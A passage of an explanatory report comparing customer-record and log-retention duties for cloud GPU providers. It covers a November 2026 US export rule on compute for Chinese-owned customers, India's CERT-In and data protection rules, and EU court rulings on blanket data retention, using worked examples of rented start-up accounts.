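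- Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. A provider relying on this exemption would have to find out what a Chinese customer was running, which providers normally cannot see.

If, after the chips arrive, a data centre begins to provide more than the threshold to listed-country companies, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a licence. A provider would therefore have reason to repeat the ownership check it made at sign-up, because a Chinese group could later buy the customer.

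Data centres that provided this much computing to such companies before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau will review applications case by case. An application would presumably name the Chinese customer, so the government would receive some customer information, but only about the companies the rule targets.

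The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the 90 days end. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and how capacity is added up are key issues for the industry to raise. The rule's summary does not specify what evidence of ownership is enough or when a provider may delete it, so privacy groups could also ask the bureau to specify both.

### Records kept as a defence

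A provider accused of breaking the rule will want to show that it did not know about a customer's Chinese parent and had no good reason to suspect one. It will probably keep the customer's answers about ownership, a company-register extract, the results of any searches, and a dated note explaining how it resolved anything suspicious. It would also want a record of how much computing each listed-country customer could use each day, because the threshold depends on capacity at the time.

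Access logs are a harder case, because a provider could face questions whether or not it keeps them. One login from Shenzhen does not establish where a company has its headquarters, since the engineer might be travelling, but hundreds would be a warning sign. A provider that kept the Berlin start-up's 1,800 monthly entries might have to explain why it had not noticed such a pattern. If it stopped recording IP addresses to avoid noticing, officials could call that deliberate avoidance. A sensible compromise would be to automatically check each login's country of origin, record any warning and the response to it, and delete the individual entries on the normal schedule.

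Chip suppliers also put commercial pressure on data centres. They too need to avoid "knowledge" of a prohibited use, so they will want assurances about a data centre's customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported, ten days before the rule took effect, that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota. Partners can show that they meet such a quota only by classifying customers as Chinese or non-Chinese. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia also warned its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

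Providers may also hesitate to delete old records. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave remote access to Chinese companies. In Wiley Rein's reading, export controls did not bar such access before November 2026. While that disagreement lasts, a provider that served Chinese customers in 2025 has a reason to keep the contracts and the legal advice it relied on.

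The law may sometimes prevent providers from collecting this information. Parker Poe's *New affiliates rule expands export control risks* (2026) warned in August that the GDPR and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that US export controls require. The firm was writing about a separate rule, then suspended, on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The GDPR warning seems too strong where the provider needs only a parent company's name and headquarters, because the regulation does not protect companies' data. It is more convincing where the provider traces ownership to individuals such as the Berlin shareholder.

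### Whether every customer's parent must go on file

Some providers could apply the rule without asking anyone about ownership. A provider whose whole linked network contains no more than 757 H200s cannot exceed the threshold, even if every customer is Chinese. A chip supplier might still ask for assurances, but the provider could respond by reporting how many chips it has.

A larger provider could use the same arithmetic for part of its capacity. Even on the stricter reading, in which all listed-country customers share one limit, it would stay within the threshold as long as:

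TPP for known listed-country customers + TPP for customers of unknown ownership ≤ 12,000,000

Suppose a provider has 10,000 H200s and rents 9,300 of them to customers whose parent companies it has confirmed are outside the listed countries. It could rent the other 700 without recording any customer's parent company, because they total only about 11.1 million TPP. That is enough for ten start-ups with 64 GPUs each, which could include both the Ohio and Berlin companies.

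This method does not work for a large cloud with thousands of small customers, because the unchecked customers would soon be renting more than 757 chips in total. Such a provider could ask each small customer only whether it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, then record the answer and the date. It would not collect an ownership chart or the names of individuals. Only customers with large rentals or warning signs would need a full investigation.

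A Chinese company could evade the tiered approach by setting up several shell companies and having each one answer no. Shell companies can also defeat a full ownership check, but a false declaration is much easier. The tiered approach leaves this risk for small rentals so that providers can collect far less about everyone else. A company limited to 64 GPUs per account would need 36 accounts to hide a rental the size of INF Tech's, and shared payment details or working patterns might reveal the connection between them.

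It is uncertain whether the bureau would accept a customer's declaration as "robust" due diligence. It probably would for a small customer with nothing suspicious in its file, if the provider follows up on customers that do look suspicious. But a provider could not use declarations as a reason to ignore what it knows about its customers as a whole. If its sales figures showed that Chinese groups rented 5 percent of its 100,000 H200s, it would know it was providing them with 5,000 chips' worth of computing, more than six times the threshold, whatever individual customers had declared.

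The rule can therefore work without a record of every customer's corporate parent. Providers may collect one anyway, because adding a field to a sign-up form is easy and a mistake could lose them their supply of chips. A written safe harbour from the bureau for small rentals would protect privacy better than any technique that a cautious provider has to devise and defend by itself.

### The Remote Access Security Act

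The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would cover the rentals that the November rule appears to miss. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology described it in February as still under consideration, and it does not appear to have become law since. The November rule does not depend on the bill because it relies on the Commerce Department's existing powers.

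Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The bureau could then control the rental itself, even for chips inside the United States, without having to show that any chips were exported or transferred.

The bill refers to access by any foreign person, not only by companies from listed countries. It could give the bureau power over the Berlin start-up's rental of GPUs in Ohio, though the bureau would still have to write a rule before the start-up needed a licence. Wise (2026), in *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that providers would need stronger customer verification and documentation of individual transactions to comply. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects more customer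 checks. The effect on records would depend heavily on whether the bureau kept a threshold.

### Retention periods that already apply

Three sets of US rules already require companies to keep some records for five or ten years. Each applies only to particular transactions, so none requires companies to keep records on all cloud customers.

| Rule | What a company must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
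| Export rules (15 CFR Part 762) | Contracts, correspondence, invoices, financial records and other documents about exports, re-exports and transfers under the regulations | Five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction |
| Sanctions rules (31 CFR 501.601) | A full record of each transaction governed by US sanctions, and of any frozen property | Ten years from the transaction, or from the release of the property |
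| Bulk sensitive data rule (28 CFR Part 202) | A full record of each transaction the rule covers; for restricted deals, also compliance policies, audit results and checks on the other party | Ten years from the transaction |

The export period is the most relevant to the November rule. For example, a supplier that ships 1,000 H200s to a Frankfurt data centre in March 2027 must keep the sale documents for at least five years, until March 2032. These would normally include any statement from the data centre about who will use the chips. If somebody diverted the chips in 2030 and the supplier learned of it, the five years would start again from the diversion. The data centre would also have to keep records if it later transferred the chips to a use that needed a licence.

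If the 2009 opinion still holds for an ordinary rental like the Berlin start-up's 64 GPUs, the rental itself is not an export, and the export rules do not require the provider to keep the start-up's login records for five years. It is less clear whether the rules cover the provider's notes on who owns the start-up. If the provider used those notes to support a statement to its chip supplier, they arguably relate to the sale of the chips.

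Sanctions rules prohibit or restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries. Since March 2025, providers have had to keep records of transactions covered by these rules for ten years instead of five, after Congress doubled the time the government has to bring a case. If a provider received a payment from a sanctioned company and froze it in 2027, it would have to keep the record for as long as the money stayed frozen and for ten years afterwards. It is not obvious that the rules cover renting GPUs to an unsanctioned company in Berlin or Ohio, but many providers will still keep the results of their sanctions checks for ten years to show that they ran them.

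The Justice Department's bulk-data rule took effect in April 2025 to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data away from China, Russia and four other countries. It can apply to a provider's own customer files, because card details and payment history count as personal financial data, and the rule treats such data on more than 10,000 Americans as "bulk". If a provider with that many individual American customers hired a Chinese contractor who could see their billing records, the deal would be restricted, and the provider would have to protect the data under federal security requirements and keep records of the deal for ten years. Those records include the contract, the security measures and the checks on the contractor, but the provider would not have to keep customers' card numbers for that long.

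A provider subject to all three rules could set a different deletion date for each type of record, but keeping every customer file for ten years may be easier, especially if one database holds ownership checks, payments and logins. None of the rules requires this, and a provider with European customers would have to justify it under the GDPR's storage limits.

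## India's duty to keep customer records for five years

Since 2022, India has required data centres and cloud companies to record who each customer is and why it is renting. They must keep the record for five years after the customer leaves, compared with two years in the 2024 US proposal. The duty covers every cloud customer, whereas US retention rules apply only to particular transactions. India's new data protection rules, published in November 2025, add a separate retention duty that is due to begin in May 2027, but they will not shorten the five-year period.

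### What providers must record

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the government agency that deals with cyberattacks. On 28 April 2022 it issued binding orders, the *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The agency said it issued them because companies sometimes did not have the information it needed to investigate an attack, or could not readily produce it.

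The customer-record duty applies to data centres, cloud providers and companies that rent out virtual private servers, which are shares of a physical machine. It also applies to virtual private network (VPN) services, which relay customers' traffic so that it reaches websites from the VPN's address instead of the customer's.

If the Ohio and Berlin start-ups each rented 64 GPUs in Mumbai from 1 to 30 June 2027 and then closed their accounts, the provider would have to keep seven items of information about each start-up until at least 30 June 2032.

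| Required item | What the provider would record about the Berlin start-up |
|---|---|
| Validated name | The company's name, after some kind of check |
| Period of hire | 1 to 30 June 2027 |
| IP addresses allotted to or used by the customer | Addresses of the rented machines, and perhaps those the engineers logged in from |
| Email address, IP address and time at sign-up | Those of whoever opened the account |
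| Purpose of hiring the service | "Training a language model", for example |
| Validated address and contact numbers | The Berlin office and its telephone number |
| Ownership pattern | The type of company and brief details of its key managers |

The directions have no nationality test, so a provider's file on a customer in Ohio would contain the same items as its file on an Indian company renting the same machines.

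The directions do not specify how a provider should validate a name. They list passports, driving licences and other identity documents only for cryptocurrency businesses, which must also keep customers' transaction records for five years. A cloud provider therefore does not have to keep card numbers or passport scans for five years. Neither the directions nor the US proposal's identification rules require a record of how many chips a customer rented.

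CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) describes "ownership pattern" as basic information on whether the customer is an individual, a partnership, a company or something else, plus the details of key managers. On that reading, a provider would not need to record the Berlin start-up's 30 percent shareholder unless they also helped to run the company. But the FAQ states that it is not a legal document, and the term itself suggests a list of shareholders, so a cautious provider might ask for the shareholder's name anyway.

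The item on IP addresses is the most useful to an investigator but also the most loosely drafted. Clouds often give the same address to several customers in turn, so a list of addresses without times might match the wrong customer. The directions require times only for sign-up, so a provider that wanted useful records would have to add the rest. If "used by" includes the addresses engineers log in from, the provider would also be keeping part of its access log for five years.

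### System logs and six-hour reports

Under a separate duty, almost every business, not just compute providers, must keep logs of all its computer systems for a rolling 180 days. The FAQ leaves the choice of logs to each industry but gives examples such as firewall logs, web server logs and records of remote logins. It says companies should record both failed and successful attempts.

The Mumbai provider could delete the start-ups' first log entries on 28 November 2027 and the last on 27 December. If the Berlin start-up stayed for years, its three engineers would make 60 entries a day, and the provider would always hold at least this many:

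60 × 180 = 10,800 entries

The directions require companies to keep these logs "within the Indian jurisdiction". CERT-In's FAQ allows storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but in the next answer CERT-In again tells providers serving users in India to keep logs in Indian jurisdiction. A company can clearly satisfy both answers only by keeping a copy in India.

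Companies must also report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing of them. Reportable incidents fall into 20 categories, including attacks on cloud services and AI systems. The FAQ limits the six-hour deadline to the more serious incidents, such as severe attacks on public infrastructure, threats to human safety, and data breaches or leaks. A company can send what it knows within six hours and add the rest later. It must include the relevant logs with its report, so after an attack on the Mumbai provider, the government could receive some of the Berlin engineers' login records even if nobody suspected the engineers of anything.

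According to CERT-In, the maximum penalty in 2022 for breaking the directions was a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both. The agency said it would use this power reasonably and only when a company deliberately broke the rules. The fine would be small for a large cloud company, but the prison term might worry its managers.

### Foreign providers and corporate customers

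When asked whether its directions apply to foreign firms with Indian customers, CERT-In replied that they apply to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents. This makes clear that foreign firms must report incidents, but leaves some doubt about whether they must register customers. Other CERT-In answers tell providers that serve users in India to appoint a contact person and keep logs, even if they have no office in the country.

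The directions clearly cover a data centre in Mumbai, whoever its customers are. They probably also cover an American cloud company that rents machines in Ohio to a customer in Pune. If the company rents the same machines to the Berlin start-up, that rental has no obvious connection to India, and the company presumably has no duties under them for that customer.

The duty also covers corporate customers. The FAQ exempts "enterprise" VPNs, meaning a company's private network for its own staff, but it does not exempt a company that rents GPUs. Providers would therefore have to keep records on both start-ups.

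### The arguments for and against

The Indian government argues that crime has grown as more people use the internet. By its figures, more than 800 million Indians were online in 2022, and it expected that number to reach 1.2 billion. Attacks often pass through several companies' machines, and investigators can reconstruct them only if each company has kept its records. This is also why the directions require companies to synchronise their computers' clocks.

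The argument is strongest when nobody notices an attack for months. Suppose a hacker used a rented server in Mumbai on 1 June 2027 and the victim discovered it on 1 January 2028, 214 days later. By then the provider could have deleted the login records under the 180-day rule, but it would still have the customer file, which might connect the server's address to a name, telephone number and sign-up email address.

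The directions require the longest retention for details that customers supply themselves, which is a weakness because those details may be false. If a hacker gave a false name, the provider would keep it for five years, but the login records that might reveal the deception would be gone after six months.

CERT-In says that it does not routinely collect customer information, but asks for it case by case after an incident. A request for logs must come from an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank. These rules limit access to the records, but the provider must store them whether or not anyone asks for them. The directions also allow CERT-In to demand information in "near real-time" and do not mention a judge. Linklaters' *New and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* warns that the agency could seek a wide range of unrelated information because its legal functions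 are so broad.

In a report for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, Singh (2022) called the requirement to log every system overbroad. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates made a constitutional argument based on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and held that any restriction on it must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim. The firm suggested limiting the duty to security logs, such as firewall logs and logs of administrators' access.

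The narrower rule would be a sensible improvement for most businesses, but it would do little for the two start-ups. Their 1,800 log entries count as administrators' access, so the rule would still require keeping the record of when the engineers worked.

Another criticism is that the duty conflicts with services that promise their users anonymity. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) pointed out that providers often design VPNs for this purpose. Such a provider cannot keep its promise while storing a validated name and address for every customer.

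### What happened after April 2022

The main duties took effect in late June 2022, but CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave micro, small and medium-sized businesses until 25 September to comply. It also gave every provider until then to start validating names, addresses and contact numbers. Large providers still had to record the other items, such as IP addresses and purpose of hire, from June.

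VPN companies reacted most strongly. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Analyzing the new CERT-In Directions* noted reports that Nord, ProtonVPN and Windscribe were considering moving their servers out of India. ExpressVPN and Surfshark announced in June 2022 that they were removing their Indian servers. Both still offered customers Indian IP addresses, using servers in Singapore and Britain.

The withdrawals left Indian investigators with fewer machines they could easily reach and no new customer records from these companies. CERT-In could argue that the directions still apply to VPNs with users in India, but enforcing them against a company with no servers or staff there would be difficult. A GPU provider can't leave as easily, because its data centre is expensive and hard to move. But its foreign customers can easily go elsewhere. The Berlin start-up, for example, could rent GPUs in Frankfurt.

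SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in 2022 with support from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The court asked the government to respond.

It is much harder to judge whether the records have helped to solve crimes. The directions do not require CERT-In to publish how often it demands customer records, how many investigations they help or how many companies it penalises. Neither the directions nor the FAQ gives the number of investigations that had failed because records were missing. Without that number, nobody outside the government can tell how large the problem was or whether keeping five years of records on every customer has reduced it. The government may have a good answer, but its published case for the rule relies on plausible reasoning rather than data.

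### A privacy law with a minimum retention period

India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act in August 2023. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) filled in the details with its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The duties fall mainly on the "data fiduciary", the company that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that processes data on a fiduciary's behalf is a "data processor".

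Rule 8(3) requires a data fiduciary to keep personal data, the associated traffic data and other logs of its processing for at least one year from the date of processing. It must then erase them unless another law or a government notification requires it to keep them longer. In the rules' example, a customer buys an e-book and then deletes their account, but the seller must still keep the order details, personal data and logs for a year from the purchase.

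India's privacy rules themselves forbid early deletion, whereas privacy laws usually make deletion the default and leave any exception to a separate law. The ban applies to every data fiduciary, whether or not any customer is suspected of wrongdoing, even though European courts have rejected laws that require similar blanket retention.

A minimum retention period can protect individuals, because a company that misuses or leaks personal data has a motive to delete the evidence, and a customer may need old logs to prove what happened. Rule 6 already meets part of this need by requiring companies to keep logs and personal data for a year so that they can detect and investigate unauthorised access. Rule 8(3) goes well beyond that, and the purposes it lists are those of the state.

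Those purposes appear in the rules' Seventh Schedule:

- use of personal data by the state in the interest of India's sovereignty, integrity or security;
- use by the state to perform any function under any Indian law, or to disclose information that the law requires;
- deciding which companies are "significant data fiduciaries", which have extra duties.

The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) called the schedule broadly worded, which seems right because "any function under any law" could cover a murder inquiry or a tax audit. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, rule 8(3) directly links investigating data breaches to keeping records. The second purpose would cover a breach inquiry, but also almost anything else a government department does.

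Under rule 23, the government can demand information for these same purposes through an authorised official. The rule does not itself require a court order. If telling the customer would be likely to harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security, the government can forbid the company to mention the demand.

The public had no opportunity to comment on the one-year duty in rule 8(3). According to Bar and Bench, the draft of January 2025 required a year's retention only for the logs and data needed to deal with unauthorised access. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 6,915 responses to the consultation on that draft shaped the final rules.

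### When the one-year duty begins

Rule 8(3) takes effect eighteen months after the rules were published. Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives the date as 13 May 2027. The Press Information Bureau dates the rules one day later than the official text does, which would move the start to 14 May.

In January 2026 MeitY proposed speeding up the timetable by bringing rule 8(3) into force within three months and rule 23 immediately, but it had not made a final decision when Storyboard18 published *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout*. The original timetable still seemed to hold in September, when Dhumal, in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, expected the Act's main duties to begin around May 2027. In October, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported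 a further order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

The regulator may not be ready by May 2027, when companies must start keeping the extra data. The Act creates a Data Protection Board to hear complaints and investigate breaches, and the rules on its structure took effect in November 2025. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, said in August that the Board had been established in law but did not exist in practice. If that is still true when the duty begins, customers will have no working board to complain to.

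### How the two sets of rules fit together

The DPDP rules do not override longer retention periods in other laws, so a provider must still keep the seven customer details for five years. CERT-In's five-year period is only a minimum, but rule 8(3) of the DPDP rules requires the provider to erase personal data once no law requires it to be kept.

Providers must in effect keep logs that contain personal data for at least one year instead of 180 days. If three engineers at a start-up in Pune each made 20 log entries a day, the start-up's provider would have to hold at least 60 × 365 = 21,900 entries at any time, about twice as many as under CERT-In's directions alone. Providers would also have to keep an individual customer's payment details for a year, which the directions don't require of cloud providers.

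The duty can extend to the data that a customer processes. In another of the rules' examples, a company hires a cloud provider to host its customer records, and the company must ensure that the provider keeps the records and logs for at least a year. The Pune start-up might rent GPUs for a month to train a model on its users' emails. If the rules' example also applies to GPU rental, the provider might have to store those emails for a year, although a customer would normally expect them to be deleted when the rental ends.

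Much of this may not apply to the Ohio and Berlin start-ups. Section 17 of the Act has an outsourcing exemption for personal data about people outside India that a company based in India processes under a contract with someone abroad. The exemption removes most of a data fiduciary's duties, apparently including the one in rule 8(3). The security duties remain, so the one-year period in rule 6 could still apply to at least some of the provider's logs.

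| Record of the June 2027 rental | Ohio or Berlin start-up | Pune start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Seven customer details | 30 June 2032 | 30 June 2032 |
| Access log, earliest deletion of the last entry | 27 December 2027, or 30 June 2028 if rule 6 applies | 30 June 2028 |
| Personal data in training material | No minimum, if the exemption applies | Probably one year after processing |

If this reading is right, India's privacy law will require longer retention for people in India than for foreigners, the reverse of the 2024 US proposal. The exemption depends on a contract with a company based in India, so it may not help a start-up that rents the same Mumbai machines through an American cloud company. It also does not stop the government from demanding any records the provider has kept.

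CERT-In also hasn't clearly explained how its rules fit with European customers' own law. When its FAQ addressed logs containing personal data protected by the GDPR, CERT-In said only that providers' existing duties of confidentiality had not changed. This leaves unclear what the Mumbai provider should do if a Berlin engineer asks it to delete their login records before the 180 days are over.

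## European court rulings against blanket log retention

Since 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has repeatedly ruled against laws that make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic records. Unless a government faced a serious threat to national security, it would break EU law by requiring these records to be kept for even 90 days, half as long as India makes companies keep system logs. The court has been more lenient about names and IP addresses, so EU law might allow a government to make compute providers keep much of their customer files, but probably not most of their access logs. None of the rulings concerned rented AI chips. The European Commission is preparing a new retention law and has not decided whether it will cover cloud companies.

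### Two rulings against keeping everything

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required EU countries to make telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when, from where and by what means, but not what they said. The directive was meant to help police investigate serious crime.

The CJEU struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014). It relied on Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protect private life and personal data. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive went further than necessary because it covered every person and every means of electronic communication, without exceptions or any required link to a crime. PILA's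 *Litigation success for Irish NGO* (2014) quotes the court's finding that the directive interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population".

National retention laws remained in place. Sweden required companies to keep everyone's records for six months, and the United Kingdom, then an EU member, allowed up to 12. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court held that EU law also forbids such national laws, even for fighting serious crime. This time it applied the 2002 e-Privacy Directive, which makes communications confidential and allows only limited exceptions.

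The court did allow targeted retention. A government could order companies to keep traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, when and how) and location data if it had objective evidence linking particular people or places to serious crime. Police would need approval from a court or an independent body before seeing the data, except in urgent cases.

### The exceptions of 2020

France and Belgium both required companies to keep data for a year, and argued that national security was their own responsibility. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court rejected that argument and held that EU law applies whenever a government makes companies keep the data. The court again rejected blanket retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, but it recognised three exceptions. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund,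 2026) describes these exceptions as the point at which the court began to "cave in" to governments.

The first exception is for national security. A government that faces a serious and genuine threat, either present or foreseeable, can order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. The order must be temporary, though the government can renew it. A court or independent body must be able to review it. According to Berthélémy and Lund, France and Denmark have renewed their orders so often that the exception has become permanent in practice.

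A government can also require companies to keep everyone's source IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. A source address identifies the connection somebody used to go online, but does not by itself reveal whom they contacted. It may be the only clue to an offence committed entirely online. The court still considered keeping these addresses a serious intrusion, because somebody could combine them with other records to trace a person's browsing.

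The rulings are least strict about civil identity data, meaning a customer's name and contact details, because it does not show when, where or with whom the customer communicated. A government can make companies keep this data to fight any crime, with no fixed time limit.

### Why ten weeks was still too long

Germany had passed a narrower law. It limited retention to ten weeks for telephone and internet connection records and four weeks for location data, and it excluded email and the websites people visited. The law had been on hold since 2017, and the CJEU ruled on it in 2022 in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH*.

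The court found that the German law also broke EU rules. Even a few weeks of traffic and location data can reveal where people live, how they spend their days and whom they know. Germany's strict rules on police access did not make the retention lawful. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the court treats keeping the data and looking at it as separate intrusions, each of which needs its own justification. India's agency defends its customer-record duty partly on the grounds that it requests records case by case. Under the European approach, that defence would address only access to the records, not the requirement to keep them.

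On the same day the court rejected a year's blanket retention of traffic data for investigating insider dealing, Euronews (2022) reported.

### The Hadopi ruling on IP addresses

Hadopi was a French agency that sent warnings to people whose internet connections had shared copyrighted films or music. Copyright holders collected IP addresses from file-sharing networks, and the agency asked internet providers for the names behind them. Providers had to keep the addresses for a year. The scheme looked unlawful under the 2020 ruling because sharing a film is not a serious crime.

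In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU nevertheless allowed governments to make providers keep everyone's IP addresses to fight any offence, if the storage arrangements prevent anybody from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. Providers must keep the addresses in "watertight" separation from identity details and other traffic data, and join them only to answer a lawful request. The judges were concerned that many online offences would otherwise go unpunished.

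La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called this ruling a "major U-turn" and complained that officials could now get names for petty purposes without prior review by a court. That is correct for a first warning, but for repeat offenders the ruling requires independent review before officials link a person's name to the titles of the works again. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that some experts see the ruling as a change of doctrine, while others would confine it to its facts.

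The court may soon allow broader retention. An advocate general, who gives the judges non-binding advice, proposed in September 2026 that the same separation could justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data, not just IP addresses. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his opinion, which concerns a Belgian law on keeping data to combat fraud and network security breaches. He still thought the Belgian law should fail, because it covers a very broad set of data without really separating it and lets providers decide some of what to keep and for how long.

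Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, urge the court to reject this advice. They acknowledge his point that providers now have to maintain a separate set of records for each legal aim, which increases the risk of leaks. But they object that he would solve this problem by lowering the standard of privacy. The case matters to cloud companies because fraud and security are also their main reasons for keeping access logs.

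### The test as it stands

| Records | Aim | Whose records | Time limit | Access by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | Any crime | Everyone's | No fixed limit | Usually no prior court approval |
| Source IP addresses | Serious crime, or any crime if providers keep them strictly separate | Everyone's | As long as strictly necessary | Prior approval if access could reveal details of private life |
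| Traffic and location data | National security, during a serious and genuine threat | Everyone's | Temporary order, renewable | Prior approval by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data | Serious crime | People or places with an objective link to it | As long as strictly necessary | Prior approval by a court or independent body |
| Existing traffic and location data, frozen after an event | Serious crime or national security | People or places connected with the event | As long as strictly necessary | Prior approval by a court or independent body |

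Officials can use data for a more important aim than the one that justified keeping it, but not for a less important one. If a provider keeps traffic data only because of a terrorist threat, police cannot search it to solve a burglary or even a murder.

The court has not specified how many days of retention are "strictly necessary", and national periods vary widely. Mildebrath and González Vidal list one year for IP addresses in Portugal and a German proposal for three months. Italy in effect requires six years' retention of traffic data that might help in organised crime and terrorism cases. Its highest criminal court has upheld that period, although Italy's data protection authority considers it disproportionate.

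### Freezing records after an event

Expedited retention, or "quick freeze", is the European form of preservation on request. Under the e-Privacy Directive, a telecoms company must normally delete traffic data or make it anonymous once it no longer needs the data to carry the communication or send a bill. After a serious crime, officials can order the company to keep what it already has. In a 2022 Irish murder case, the CJEU said that such an order can cover the victim, the victim's contacts and the area where the crime happened, as well as suspects.

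Like a US preservation request, such an order covers only existing data and does not by itself give officials access, as Ireland's parliament heard in a debate (Oireachtas, 2024). Mildebrath and González Vidal found that data can be frozen for 30 days in Slovenia and 90 days in Spain, each renewable once. Austria allows 12 months.

Suppose an attacker takes over the Berlin start-up's account with a provider that deletes log entries after 90 days. If police send an order 40 days after the attack, the provider will still have the relevant entries. If the victim doesn't notice the attack for 214 days, as in the Indian example, the provider will have deleted those entries before police can order it to freeze them.

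France has found a way around the rulings against blanket retention. Its investigators can apparently freeze data that providers hold only because of a national security order, and then use it in criminal cases. This gives police the benefit of blanket retention without a law that openly provides for it, and it is hard to reconcile with the court's rule against using data for a less important aim than the one it was retained for.

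### Whether the rulings reach cloud hosting

A cloud company could argue that these cases do not apply to it. Most of them interpret the e-Privacy Directive, whose retention rules apply to services that carry communications between people or connect them to the internet. A GPU provider mainly sells processing. When an engineer in Berlin logs in to a rented machine, the provider is one end of the connection rather than the company carrying it.

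Compute providers' logs also reveal less than phone records, which cover nearly the whole population and can show who a person's friends are, what illnesses they have and where they sleep. The logs mostly show what a small group of people did at work. Outside telecoms, EU law sometimes requires long retention. Banks must keep customers' identity and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends, under rules against money laundering.

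The 2020 judgment dealt with hosting companies as well as telecoms companies. French law made hosts keep a year of data about people who created content on their services, including names, contact and payment details, and the date and time of each operation. These fields closely resemble the US list. The court held that the GDPR rules out a general duty on hosts to keep personal data of this kind, and applied its telecoms reasoning by analogy. The French duty concerned material that hosts stored for the public, which does not include a private training run, but the court's reasoning does not obviously depend on that difference.

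The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also binds EU lawmakers. They could exempt cloud companies from the e-Privacy Directive or amend the GDPR, but they could not use such legislation to remove the Charter rights that the Court of Justice relied on when it struck down the 2006 Data Retention Directive. The court has applied those rights beyond telecoms. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it ruled that governments could not keep all air passengers' records for five years, and set a six-month limit for passengers with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime.

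The rulings probably apply to compute providers, though a court might accept longer retention for business accounts than for private phones. The case for applying them is strongest for access logs and weakest for records about companies, because the Charter's right to data protection mainly covers individuals.

### Which fields would survive in a European copy

If the EU copied the 2024 US list of customer details and the rule that providers keep them for two years after an account closes, a literal copy would apply to foreigners. The provider would have to keep these records on the Ohio start-up, while the Berlin start-up would be exempt once the provider had confirmed its status. This would not count as targeting, because the court requires objective and non-discriminatory criteria with some link to serious crime, and being based in Ohio does not provide that link.

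| Field | Closest category in the rulings | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, address, email and telephone number | Civil identity | Survives, probably for the full two years |
| Beneficial owner's name and address | None | Probably survives if the law's aim requires it |
| Card, account or wallet identifier | Unsettled, but close to identity | Probably survives without a full payment history |
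| IP address at sign-up | Source IP address | Survives for a limited time |
| IP addresses of later logins, with times | Source IP address | Might survive for some months in a separate store |
| Date and time of every action | Traffic data | Fails as a duty covering everyone |

Germany already requires telecoms companies to keep subscriber details throughout a contract and for one year afterwards, so keeping names and addresses for two years would not go much further. The case law is less clear on beneficial owners. In 2022 the CJEU struck down an EU rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, but it objected to public access, not to collecting the names for officials.

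The retention period makes the log particularly vulnerable. If the Ohio start-up's three engineers made 60 entries a day for five years, the provider would hold this many when the account closed:

60 × 365 × 5 = 109,500 entries

It would have to keep them all for another two years, when the oldest would be seven years old. Under the ten-week period in the German law that failed, it would have held about 4,200 entries at once. A narrower reading of the US clause, under which providers keep only the logins they need to verify who controls an account, would be much easier to defend.

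Instead of requiring storage, the EU could also make providers automatically scan all their logs for suspicious patterns. The 2020 ruling limits this too, allowing governments to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only for national security and for a limited time. A person must also check each match.

A permanent anti-hacking law that required data retention for every cloud customer would be difficult to justify under the national security exception, which requires a serious current or foreseeable threat. Data retained under that exception would also be unavailable for ordinary fraud or hacking investigations, which are a large part of the reason for retaining it.

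### The case for keeping more

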